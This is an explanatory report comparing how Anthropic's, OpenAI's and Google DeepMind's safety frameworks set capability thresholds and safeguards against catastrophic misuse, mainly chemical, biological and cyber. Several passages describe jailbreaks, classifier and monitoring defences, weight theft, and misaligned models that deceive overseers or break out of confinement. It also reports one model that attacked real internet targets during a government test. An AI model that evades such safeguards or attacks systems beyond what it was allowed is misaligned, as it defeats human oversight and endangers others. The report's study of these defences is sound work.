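# How AI developers' safety frameworks handle catastrophic misuse: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

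## What the three frameworks are and where they came from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable AI models: Claude, the GPT series behind ChatGPT, and Gemini. Each company has published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities in its models to the protections it will put in place. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require large developers to have one.

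Much of each framework deals with catastrophic misuse, which means people deliberately using a model, or a stolen copy of one, to cause mass harm. For example, someone might want help growing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid's control systems. Vaccine researchers and network defenders want much of the same help, so a developer that removed this knowledge from its models would make them much less useful.

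### The if-then idea

In all three frameworks, the developer makes a conditional promise. It describes in advance a level of ability that would make a model seriously dangerous, called a capability threshold, and the safeguards such a model would need. If tests later suggest that a model has reached the threshold, those safeguards must be in place, usually before the company takes some further step such as releasing the model.

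OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, includes a threshold called High for models that could give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model that can only recite textbook biology falls below this threshold. Once a model reaches it, OpenAI must have working safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company, and must protect the model from theft to a matching standard.

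OpenAI runs automated tests before release to find out which kind of model it has. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the group concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, the company writes a second report describing the possible routes to severe harm, the safeguard that addresses each route, and how well each safeguard works. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

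The promise is conditional partly because nobody could say in 2023 when models would become dangerous in these ways. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it first published its framework well before its models came near the thresholds, as a guide to spotting progress and planning a response. A conditional rule also restricts a company little while its models are weak, which makes the rule easier to agree to. It becomes harder to keep later, when the models are valuable and competitors are close behind.

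This if-then promise can fail in two ways. The developer may not notice that the "if" has come true, because its tests miss an ability that a determined user could draw out. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The developer may also not have worked out the "then". For its upper threshold, called Critical, OpenAI did not yet know in April 2025 what safeguards would be adequate, so its rule was to halt further development until it did.

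### How misuse happens and what stands in its way

The frameworks focus on uplift, which is how much more likely or able someone is to cause harm with a model than without it. They look at the difference because a would-be poisoner can already use a library and a search engine. Uplift depends on the point of comparison. OpenAI measures its High biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measures its most advanced weapons threshold against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past matters because if a company compared each model with the one before it, every step might look small while the total kept growing.

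People can try to get dangerous help from a developer's own product. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model answers anyway. A universal jailbreak, which works across many questions, is more serious than one that works for a single question because it could give someone help throughout a whole project.

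Since refusals can fail, developers add other barriers around the model. A plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website, describes how these barriers work together. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check the user's request and the model's answer as the model produces it, so they can stop a dangerous answer partway. Slower monitoring then checks the traffic again. In one version of the plan, a small, cheap model would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When staff learn of a new jailbreak, either from this monitoring or from outsiders paid to find one, they fix the weakness and retrain the classifiers on it.

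The plan also allowed exceptions for users, such as safety testers, who have a legitimate need for answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic proposed to vet these partners for trustworthiness and for the value of their work before loosening the safeguards. This arrangement, commonly called trusted access, relies partly on assessing users rather than their requests.

None of these barriers helps if someone steals the model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The classifiers and monitoring remain on the developer's servers, and the thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The frameworks therefore combine safeguards on use with security for the weights.

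The balance between the two depends on the threat. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that its main weapons concern at the time was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak seemed more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is plausible for amateurs, who would have trouble stealing a model, but weaker for a state or a well-funded group that needs only one copy.

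### Misuse and models acting on their own

The frameworks also cover a different danger, in which no person intends the harm. A model might pursue a goal its developers never intended, deceive its overseers, or break out of its test environment. The usual word for such a model is misaligned. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), distinguishes the two dangers by what each depends on. Whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back.

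OpenAI's framework makes the same division between malicious users and misaligned models. To show that its safeguards work against malicious users, the company can argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitors will catch the users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Vetting customers does not stop a misaligned model from misbehaving inside the lab, so for that risk the company needs other arguments, such as that the model cannot carry out the harmful task alone or lacks the permissions to act.

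Still, the two dangers involve some of the same abilities, such as hacking. A model good enough to automate attacks for a criminal may also be good enough to get past the software that confines and monitors it. OpenAI's framework therefore attaches safeguards against misuse for public release and against misalignment for large-scale internal use to its High cyber threshold.

### From the first policies to the present versions

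Anthropic published the first of the three frameworks on 19 September 2023. The company modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens, and defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with increasingly strict protections. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the framework's central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

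OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a framework it labelled a beta. OpenAI (2023) described it as a living document setting out how the company would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind came third and dates version 1.0 of its framework to 17 May 2024.

Days later the practice spread to other companies, when sixteen developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the commitments mostly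 confirmed existing practice. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress just before the Paris summit, it cited the framework it had published in December 2023. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its own framework in the same week.

The revisions since then have tended to replace fixed rules with judgement. For example, Anthropic had relied on tests specified in advance, but under version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, it would instead argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, using whatever evidence seemed best at the time. The new version also replaced detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of the result they should achieve, and "ASL", which had applied to models as well, came to mean only a set of protections. Anthropic said it loosened the testing rules because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. That is a sensible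 reason, but the looser rules also give outsiders less to check the company against.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In version 2.1, on 31 March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, on 14 May, introduced the narrower security standard. That month Anthropic also activated ASL-3, the set of protections it still uses to guard against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons.

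OpenAI's version 2 appeared between those two, on 15 April 2025. It removed persuasion, one of the original risk areas, which OpenAI would handle through its other policies. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for research and set no thresholds for them, partly because OpenAI thought it impossible to study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which had played no part in its decisions, and kept High and Critical.

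Google DeepMind moved to version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025 and to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), which marks an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but less than severe.

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, separating what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It updated the policy four more times by July. Only one update, version 3.3 of 26 May, changed a weapons threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The others dealt mainly with automated AI research and Anthropic's published risk assessments.

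### The versions in force in December 2026

The latest known version of Anthropic's policy is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's is 3.1. OpenAI's is still version 2, from April 2025, but the company has said it is no longer enough.

That admission came on 18 August 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early tests of an unreleased model named Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and that it would "evolve" the document to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) went further, reporting that a rewrite was already under way and that most of the text dated from 2023. The claim about the text's age needs some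 qualification, because OpenAI had changed much of the framework in 2025.

OpenAI has not published a successor to its Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra as the company's first Critical model under the existing framework, although OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to update it before any model reached that level. Four weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wanted before large training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes OpenAI's safeguards for research, internal use and public release in turn. OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to show how its practices line up with new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It supplements the Preparedness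 Framework, which remains the foundation.

A company can also act outside its framework. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace. Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it to.

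The frameworks differ most in when they require safeguards. OpenAI requires them at particular stages in a model's life. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse for general release, which cannot happen until the company approves a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Anthropic now promises to keep its protections running continuously but doesn't name a stage by which a new model must have them.

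| Framework | Names of thresholds | Misuse areas covered | When safeguards against misuse are due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Non-novel and novel chemical/biological weapons production | Chemical and biological weapons | No stated deadline before training, internal use or release; ASL-3 protections stay in place throughout. A promise to delay applies only in certain scenarios involving competitors |
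| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | High: before external release, with security controls during development. Critical: during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Level (CCL) and Tracked Capability Level (TCL) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | For CCLs, before general release |

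## Which misuse harms the frameworks cover

All three frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons. They differ on cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and manipulation, partly because each company has its own standard for how severe a harm must be before its framework applies.

### How much harm is enough

Only OpenAI gives numbers, defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that stopped a large country's payment systems for weeks could qualify on economic losses alone. A poisoning that killed two hundred people probably would not qualify. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms through its other safety work.

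OpenAI does not specify whether the harm must come from one event or can add up across many smaller ones, so its numbers are less exact than they look. Its reasons for tracking cyberattacks suggest that smaller events can count together, since one danger it describes is a large increase in the attacks that already happen.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning: the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It chose not to adopt any legal definition and addresses those in separate compliance documents. Taken literally, this definition sets a far higher bar than OpenAI's. An attack that killed five thousand people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, but it would not threaten humanity's existence and might not destabilise any global system. The policy's only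 concrete benchmark is in its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes severe harm from harm that is "significant but not severe", without giving a figure for either. For a risk of severe harm, it calls for a safety case and recommends a level of security for the model's weights. For significant harm, the company needs neither, but still assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards. Among the misuse risks, only weapons have a threshold for significant harm, so a model that could help with significant but not severe cyberattacks reaches no threshold.

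OpenAI's definition includes a number, so outsiders can compare the company's decisions with it. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the people who judge whether a harm is bad enough also decide what "bad enough" means. Almost everyone agrees that a pandemic would be a disaster, so the hardest question is usually how likely a model is to contribute to such a disaster, and none of the three definitions includes a probability.

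The companies also differ on whose misuse their frameworks cover. Google DeepMind is mainly concerned with outsiders who use a released or stolen model, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough for its own staff. OpenAI wants its protections for Critical models to hold against malicious insiders too. Anthropic recommends that developers guard against their own employees, including the chief executive, once models can automate AI research.

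### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is the size of the possible harm. Tracking a risk means setting thresholds, testing for them and preparing safeguards. OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion in April 2025. An example of this risk is a foreign government using a model to hold millions of personalised conversations with voters, hoping to swing a national election. OpenAI has said that persuasion does not fit its criteria, but it has not said which ones persuasion fails, so the verdicts below are only a plausible reconstruction.

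1. Plausible: OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm. The path to a changed election result is easy to describe. Getting from there to thousands of deaths takes further steps, such as a disputed result that leads to civil war. The example passes, but only just.
2. Measurable: OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm. Researchers can measure people's opinions before and after they talk to a model, but a change of opinion in an experiment is poor evidence of how people will vote, and worse evidence of how many might die. This one is doubtful.
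3. Severe: there must be a plausible scenario that meets the numerical definition. A stolen election is a grave harm, but the main loss is to self-government, which OpenAI's definition does not count. The example probably fails here, unless the scenario also includes mass violence or an economic collapse.
4. Net new: the outcome must be out of reach without frontier AI, using tools like those available in 2021. OpenAI takes scale, cost and the type of attacker into account. Propagandists already had fake accounts and targeted advertising in 2021, but they could not afford a long personal conversation with every voter. The example passes.
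5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel the harm immediately, or there must be no feasible way to remedy it. Persuasion takes weeks, during which platforms can remove accounts and opponents can reply. An election result is harder to undo, so this is arguable, but the example probably fails.

A pathogen that spreads easily does much better. Its victims count directly towards the numerical definition, and nobody can recall it after its release.

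OpenAI's explanation points to the third criterion, since it contrasts persuasion with the framework's specific definition of severe harm. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on technical standards and state laws for showing where online content comes from. In place of a threshold, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations into misuse, including influence operations.

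These measures may well do more against everyday propaganda than a threshold set at thousands of deaths. But if a future OpenAI model were far more persuasive than any before it, the framework would not require the company to measure that ability or add safeguards before release.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as they interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

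Under this wording, the model must have its effect systematically, so talking a single user into something terrible would not be enough. It must change what people do as well as what they believe, and it must do so through interaction with them. The foreign government's millions of conversations would fit that description, but large numbers of machine-written articles might not, since their readers never interact with the model.

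Flynn and colleagues wrote that the threshold put into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. However, the framework describes no tests specific to manipulation, only the general procedure for all its thresholds. In that procedure, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" based on specific threat scenarios and gives the model the extra software and computing power a real attacker might add. It also sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level so that it has time to respond before a later model reaches that level.

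That procedure is harder to apply to manipulation than to hacking, where a tester can watch a model break into a practice system. To test whether a model can change people's behaviour in a high-stakes situation, testers must either put real people in one, which may be unethical, or use a milder substitute and guess how far the result carries over. The framework also does not list the high-stakes contexts or define how large a change would be "substantial". Google DeepMind labels the threshold exploratory, calls research into severe harm from manipulation "nascent", and warns that its approach may change substantially.

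Google DeepMind expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other threats and thinks that society can defend itself. Both views count against including persuasion under OpenAI's criteria, but Google DeepMind uses them only to argue against very costly security for the model's weights, and it keeps its threshold for manipulation. That seems the better way to handle an uncertain risk, as long as the company develops the tests for it. Without them, Google DeepMind is committed to little more than OpenAI, which has no such threshold.

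### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Google DeepMind has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers help given to people with low to medium resources. It judges this help against reference scenarios that the framework does not describe, so readers cannot tell whether any involve a nuclear device. People with such limited resources would struggle to build one anyway, so the nuclear coverage may matter little in practice.

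OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a Research Category, its label for risks that do not meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The harm from a nuclear weapon would be severe enough, but the main difficulty is measuring the risk, because so much of the subject is classified. OpenAI also points out that although basic facts about weapon design are public, a builder would still need fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of secret expertise.

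These arguments are weaker for radiological weapons, because a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, needs neither fissile material nor a classified design. OpenAI gives nuclear risks priority over radiological ones because it expects them to be much more severe. It also builds safeguards against dangerous questions about making weapons and checks how reliably its models refuse them. If a model became able to give real help, OpenAI plans to strengthen those safeguards in consultation with the US government, but it has not defined a capability level at which it must do so.

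In 2025, Anthropic's policy still grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but since the February 2026 rewrite its weapons thresholds have named only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for leaving out the other two. A separate threshold for automated research could still cover nuclear weapons indirectly, because it mentions weapons development as a field where sudden progress could upset the balance of power. However, Anthropic's tests for that threshold currently cover only AI research.

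### Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks

The frameworks differ most on hacking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have cyber thresholds, but Anthropic has none. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern misaligned models and automated research. Anthropic's earlier policy, from October 2024, described cyber operations as a capability that would "require significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

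Anthropic does not explain the omission in its current policy. It comes closest to doing so in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, where it argued that concentrating on a few risks was a better way to develop strong safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It gave cyberattacks as an example of the risks it handles elsewhere. It addresses them through threat intelligence, which means watching how attackers use its models and developing defences.

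According to the same report, Anthropic prioritises threats that are both potentially very damaging and likely, and for which AI clearly adds to what other technology already makes possible. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. It also favours prevention where a threat would give little warning.

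Anthropic did not publicly apply these criteria to cyberattacks, and they give reasons both for and against covering them. Cyberattacks are common, and AI clearly makes them easier. But even the worst so far have fallen well short of destabilising global systems, and a rise in smaller attacks might give defenders some warning of larger ones, whereas a new pathogen might come without warning. OpenAI's definition counts economic damage, which makes cyberattacks easy to include, while most cyberattacks would never be as severe as Anthropic's examples of catastrophe.

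Another argument for a short list is the work needed to resist jailbreaks. The Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described how much this took even for chemical and biological weapons. Teams across the company had to build classifiers into its products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide on exemption requests. Many legitimate programmers and security staff ask questions that look like hacking, so the same approach to cyberattacks could disrupt far more ordinary work. The post leaves open whether it is better to be highly resistant to jailbreaks on a few topics or somewhat resistant on many.

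Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He called it "odd, even now" to leave cyber out of the core threats. He understood the argument that cyberattacks were not catastrophic enough on their own (his wording, not Anthropic's), but thought the company had to deal with them in practice. More generally, he worried that a company that picks a few threats to analyse will come to treat them as the only ones that matter.

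The August report supports his objection. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on ai.rud.is, a security blogger pointed out that the report had no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber, yet cyber accounted for more of its changes than any other subject. For instance, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because its Mythos 5 model had attacked real targets on the internet during a British government test. The company was also moving towards keeping user data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly to catch hacking campaigns whose individual requests look harmless.

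In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* lists the tests of cybersecurity skills separately from those connected with the policy. OpenAI could make a similar decision under its framework. It slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

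This record is the best answer to Mowshowitz's objection, and he accepts part of it. He expects Anthropic and its rivals to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it has not. But he thinks companies should honour thresholds set in advance, because they will find reasons to make exceptions when they are in a hurry to release a model. Without a cyber threshold, Anthropic could release the next Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any promise in its policy. It could at least start rating cyber risk publicly without adding a threshold, since the policy treats the four existing threats as the minimum that a Risk Report must cover.

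## The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

A model can make a chemical or biological attack more likely by helping many people with little training make a known weapon, or by helping a few experts make a new and worse one. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for the first danger and another for the second. Google DeepMind also has two thresholds, but it separates them by how much harm would result.

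| Threshold | Who gets help | With what weapon | How much of the work | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical training | Chemical or biological, potentially catastrophic | Making or obtaining it, and deploying it | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | New chemical or biological, on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Everything from design to deployment | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 |
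| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical | Creating it | "Meaningful" help that enables success | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (first route) | An expert | New and highly dangerous | Developing it | Enough to enable success | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (second route) | Nobody; the model works alone | Regulated or new biological | The full engineering or synthesis cycle | Complete automation | Not stated |
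| Google DeepMind, CCL | People with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Not stated | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, TCL | People with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Not stated | Enough for a material risk of significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |

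### Help for people with basic training

Anthropic's non-novel threshold applies to models that can "significantly help" individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Millions of people have such a degree. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

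The model must help these people make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. On a literal reading, a model that could guide someone through making a weapon but not through using it would not meet the threshold. The weapon must also have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so helping someone poison a single household would not count. Anthropic's summary of the equivalent threshold in 2025 did not include this condition.

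OpenAI's High threshold also concerns novices, but it covers only the creation of a known biological or chemical threat, so a model could reach it before reaching Anthropic's threshold. The model must provide enough help for the novice to succeed. The threshold itself includes no minimum death toll. The minimum comes from OpenAI's general definition of High, a capability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI expects that harm to be more frequent terrorist attacks with familiar types of weapons.

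OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them to rate the whole biological and chemical category, because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. It still builds safeguards against both. But a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could become dangerous without the rating showing it.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

A model reaches Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level (CCL) for weapons when its help to people with low to medium resources would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind describes a CCL in general as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, but this one specifies only a result. The level applies whether the weapon is known or new, and whether the model gives advice or runs the whole project, as long as enough harm would follow in one of the company's unpublished scenarios.

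Google DeepMind's framework does not define "low to medium resourced". A small terrorist cell would presumably qualify and a major state would not, but a group with several million dollars might or might not. The threshold's full name, "CBRN uplift level 1", would allow for a second level covering stronger groups, but Google DeepMind has not set one.

The Tracked Capability Level covers the same people but lesser harm. A researcher at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, giving a personal view in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower level because it makes the company assess and reduce risks before they become severe, and suggested that other developers consider something similar. The researcher also objected that the two weapons thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google DeepMind does not explain what the distinction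 means in practice.

That is almost right, but the wording also differs in a second way, since the CCL concerns expected harm and the TCL concerns a "material risk" of attacks. Expected harm depends on both the likelihood and size of an attack, while a material risk could depend on likelihood alone. Google DeepMind does not say whether it intended this difference. The objection is still strong, because the company could avoid writing a safety case by classing a foreseeable attack as significant.

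### Help for experts with new weapons

Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold describes a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. The model would let this team take a new weapon from design to deployment without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

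The model only has to replace the one specialist the team could not hire, while the others still supply the money and the laboratory work. The definition assumes that the main barrier to new weapons is currently the lack of this specialist's knowledge. If something else stops the team, such as too little hands-on practice, the project would fail even with a model that matched the specialist's knowledge. That model would be below the threshold, because the team has to be able to finish.

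OpenAI's Critical threshold can be reached in two ways. In the first, the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. OpenAI warns that the spread of this ability could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few defences. If a model helped one of the world's best specialists develop such a threat, and she could not have done it alone, the model would reach Critical. It might not reach Anthropic's threshold, because it would not be replacing anyone.

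A model also reaches Critical if people can connect it to equipment and it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". The threat can be a known one that governments already regulate. This second route doesn't cover chemical weapons, although the first one could.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test relevant to the second route. Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own, using three harmless organisms as stand-ins. Because the workflow was simulated, even a perfect score would not establish whether the model could do the same work with real equipment.

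OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are far apart, so a model that can only just help a beginner gets the same rating, and the same standard of safeguards, as one that can almost help an expert invent a pathogen. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat its new agent as High for biological and chemical capability. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, and both new models, Astra and Sol, came out as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

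### What Anthropic changed in May 2026

Anthropic says it revised its novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3 so that the wording would "better track the threat model of concern", meaning the specific way it expects a model to contribute to an attack. It gives no other reason and does not say what the earlier wording had missed.

Anthropic's May 2025 threshold gives some idea of how the company's thinking has changed, although some of the differences may date from the February 2026 rewrite. The 2025 threshold concerned moderately resourced state programmes, which already had expert teams. A model could help them by designing new weapons, greatly reducing technical barriers or substantially speeding up existing work.

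The present threshold covers more groups than the 2025 threshold, because the team receiving help need not belong to a state. Anthropic says it focuses on teams that would be realistic for actual attackers. But the present threshold covers fewer kinds of help. A model that cut a state programme's schedule from ten years to five could have reached the 2025 threshold, but it would not reach the present one if the state already employed the specialists it needed.

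Anthropic may have wanted to distinguish helping people who can already make these weapons work faster from giving more people the ability to make them. Focusing on the latter is sensible because it does more to increase the number of groups that could cause a pandemic. It is also somewhat easier to test, since researchers can compare a model's work with a specialist's on the same harmless problem but can't run a trial on a state weapons programme. The drawback is that Anthropic no longer has a weapons threshold for a model that mainly helps a hostile state work faster.

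### The choice of baseline

OpenAI's High threshold measures models against a 2021 baseline that assumes "unlimited access" to the tools of that year. A patient novice with such access to search engines and scientific databases could find a great deal, so on a strict reading, a model that only saves the novice time might not meet the threshold.

Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023, which include early versions of systems like GPT-4, so help that those models could already give does not count towards the threshold. This exclusion probably matters little, since a 2023 model could hardly have replaced a world-leading specialist. The same baseline would matter more for novices, but Anthropic gives no baseline in its threshold for non-novel weapons, so it could in principle compare a model with whatever is available at the time.

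Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, but the company gives no date for it, so the baseline can move. If laboratory services become cheaper and easier to use, a novice without AI will be able to do more, and the part of the danger that the company attributes to its model may shrink even as the total danger grows. It is also unclear whether specialised protein-design tools count as generative AI, which could greatly affect how capable the imagined attacker is.

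Under all three stated baselines, a company can't argue that its model is below a threshold just because a rival already sells one that is equally dangerous. Rivals' models can still affect how strong the company's safeguards must be.

### A worked example

Expected harm is the number of people who try, multiplied by their chance of success and by the harm from each success. A model could increase any of the three. The numbers in this table are invented, and the example counts only deaths.

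| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model | Deaths per success | Additional expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, known weapon | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Expert teams, known weapon | 10 | 50% | 70% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Expert teams, new weapon | 10 | 1% | 21% | 10 million | 20 million |

The model raises the novices' chance of success by one percentage point, which means ten more successful attacks over a thousand attempts. It raises the expert teams' chance by twenty points, which means two more over ten attempts. If both groups use the same weapon, the rise among novices does five times as much harm as the rise among experts.

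A new weapon would reverse the result even if it killed far fewer than ten million people. At 25,000 deaths per success, the ten expert teams would add as much expected harm as the thousand novices, and above that they would add more.

The novice case would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's CCL. It would also reach Anthropic's non-novel threshold if the model helped with deployment and the company considered 5,000 deaths catastrophic. The new-weapon case would probably reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold if the model did the work of a missing specialist. It would reach Google DeepMind's CCL only if the teams had no more than medium resources.

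Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds don't cover a model that only helps expert teams with a known weapon. The lower thresholds cover help to less skilled people, and the upper ones cover novel weapons or models that can do the work alone. This gap remains even if the help would lead to 10,000 additional deaths, which is well above OpenAI's minimum for severe harm. In practice, a model that helped experts this much would probably help novices too, so the lower thresholds might still apply. The gap would matter most for a model whose advice only an expert could use.

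The formula also shows that Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous. Suppose the model raised the novices' chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point. A thousand attempts would then add 500 expected deaths, even though each successful attack would kill 5,000. This model might be below the CCL if the company means that the expected total must be severe, but it has reached the CCL if the company means that severe attacks must become more likely.

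### How many novices are enough

In the first case of the example, about 1 novice in 100 succeeds with the model's help, and it is unclear whether that would meet the High threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. With a thousand attempts and 5,000 deaths per success, the first reading gives 500 expected deaths and the second gives five million. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is ambiguous in the same way.

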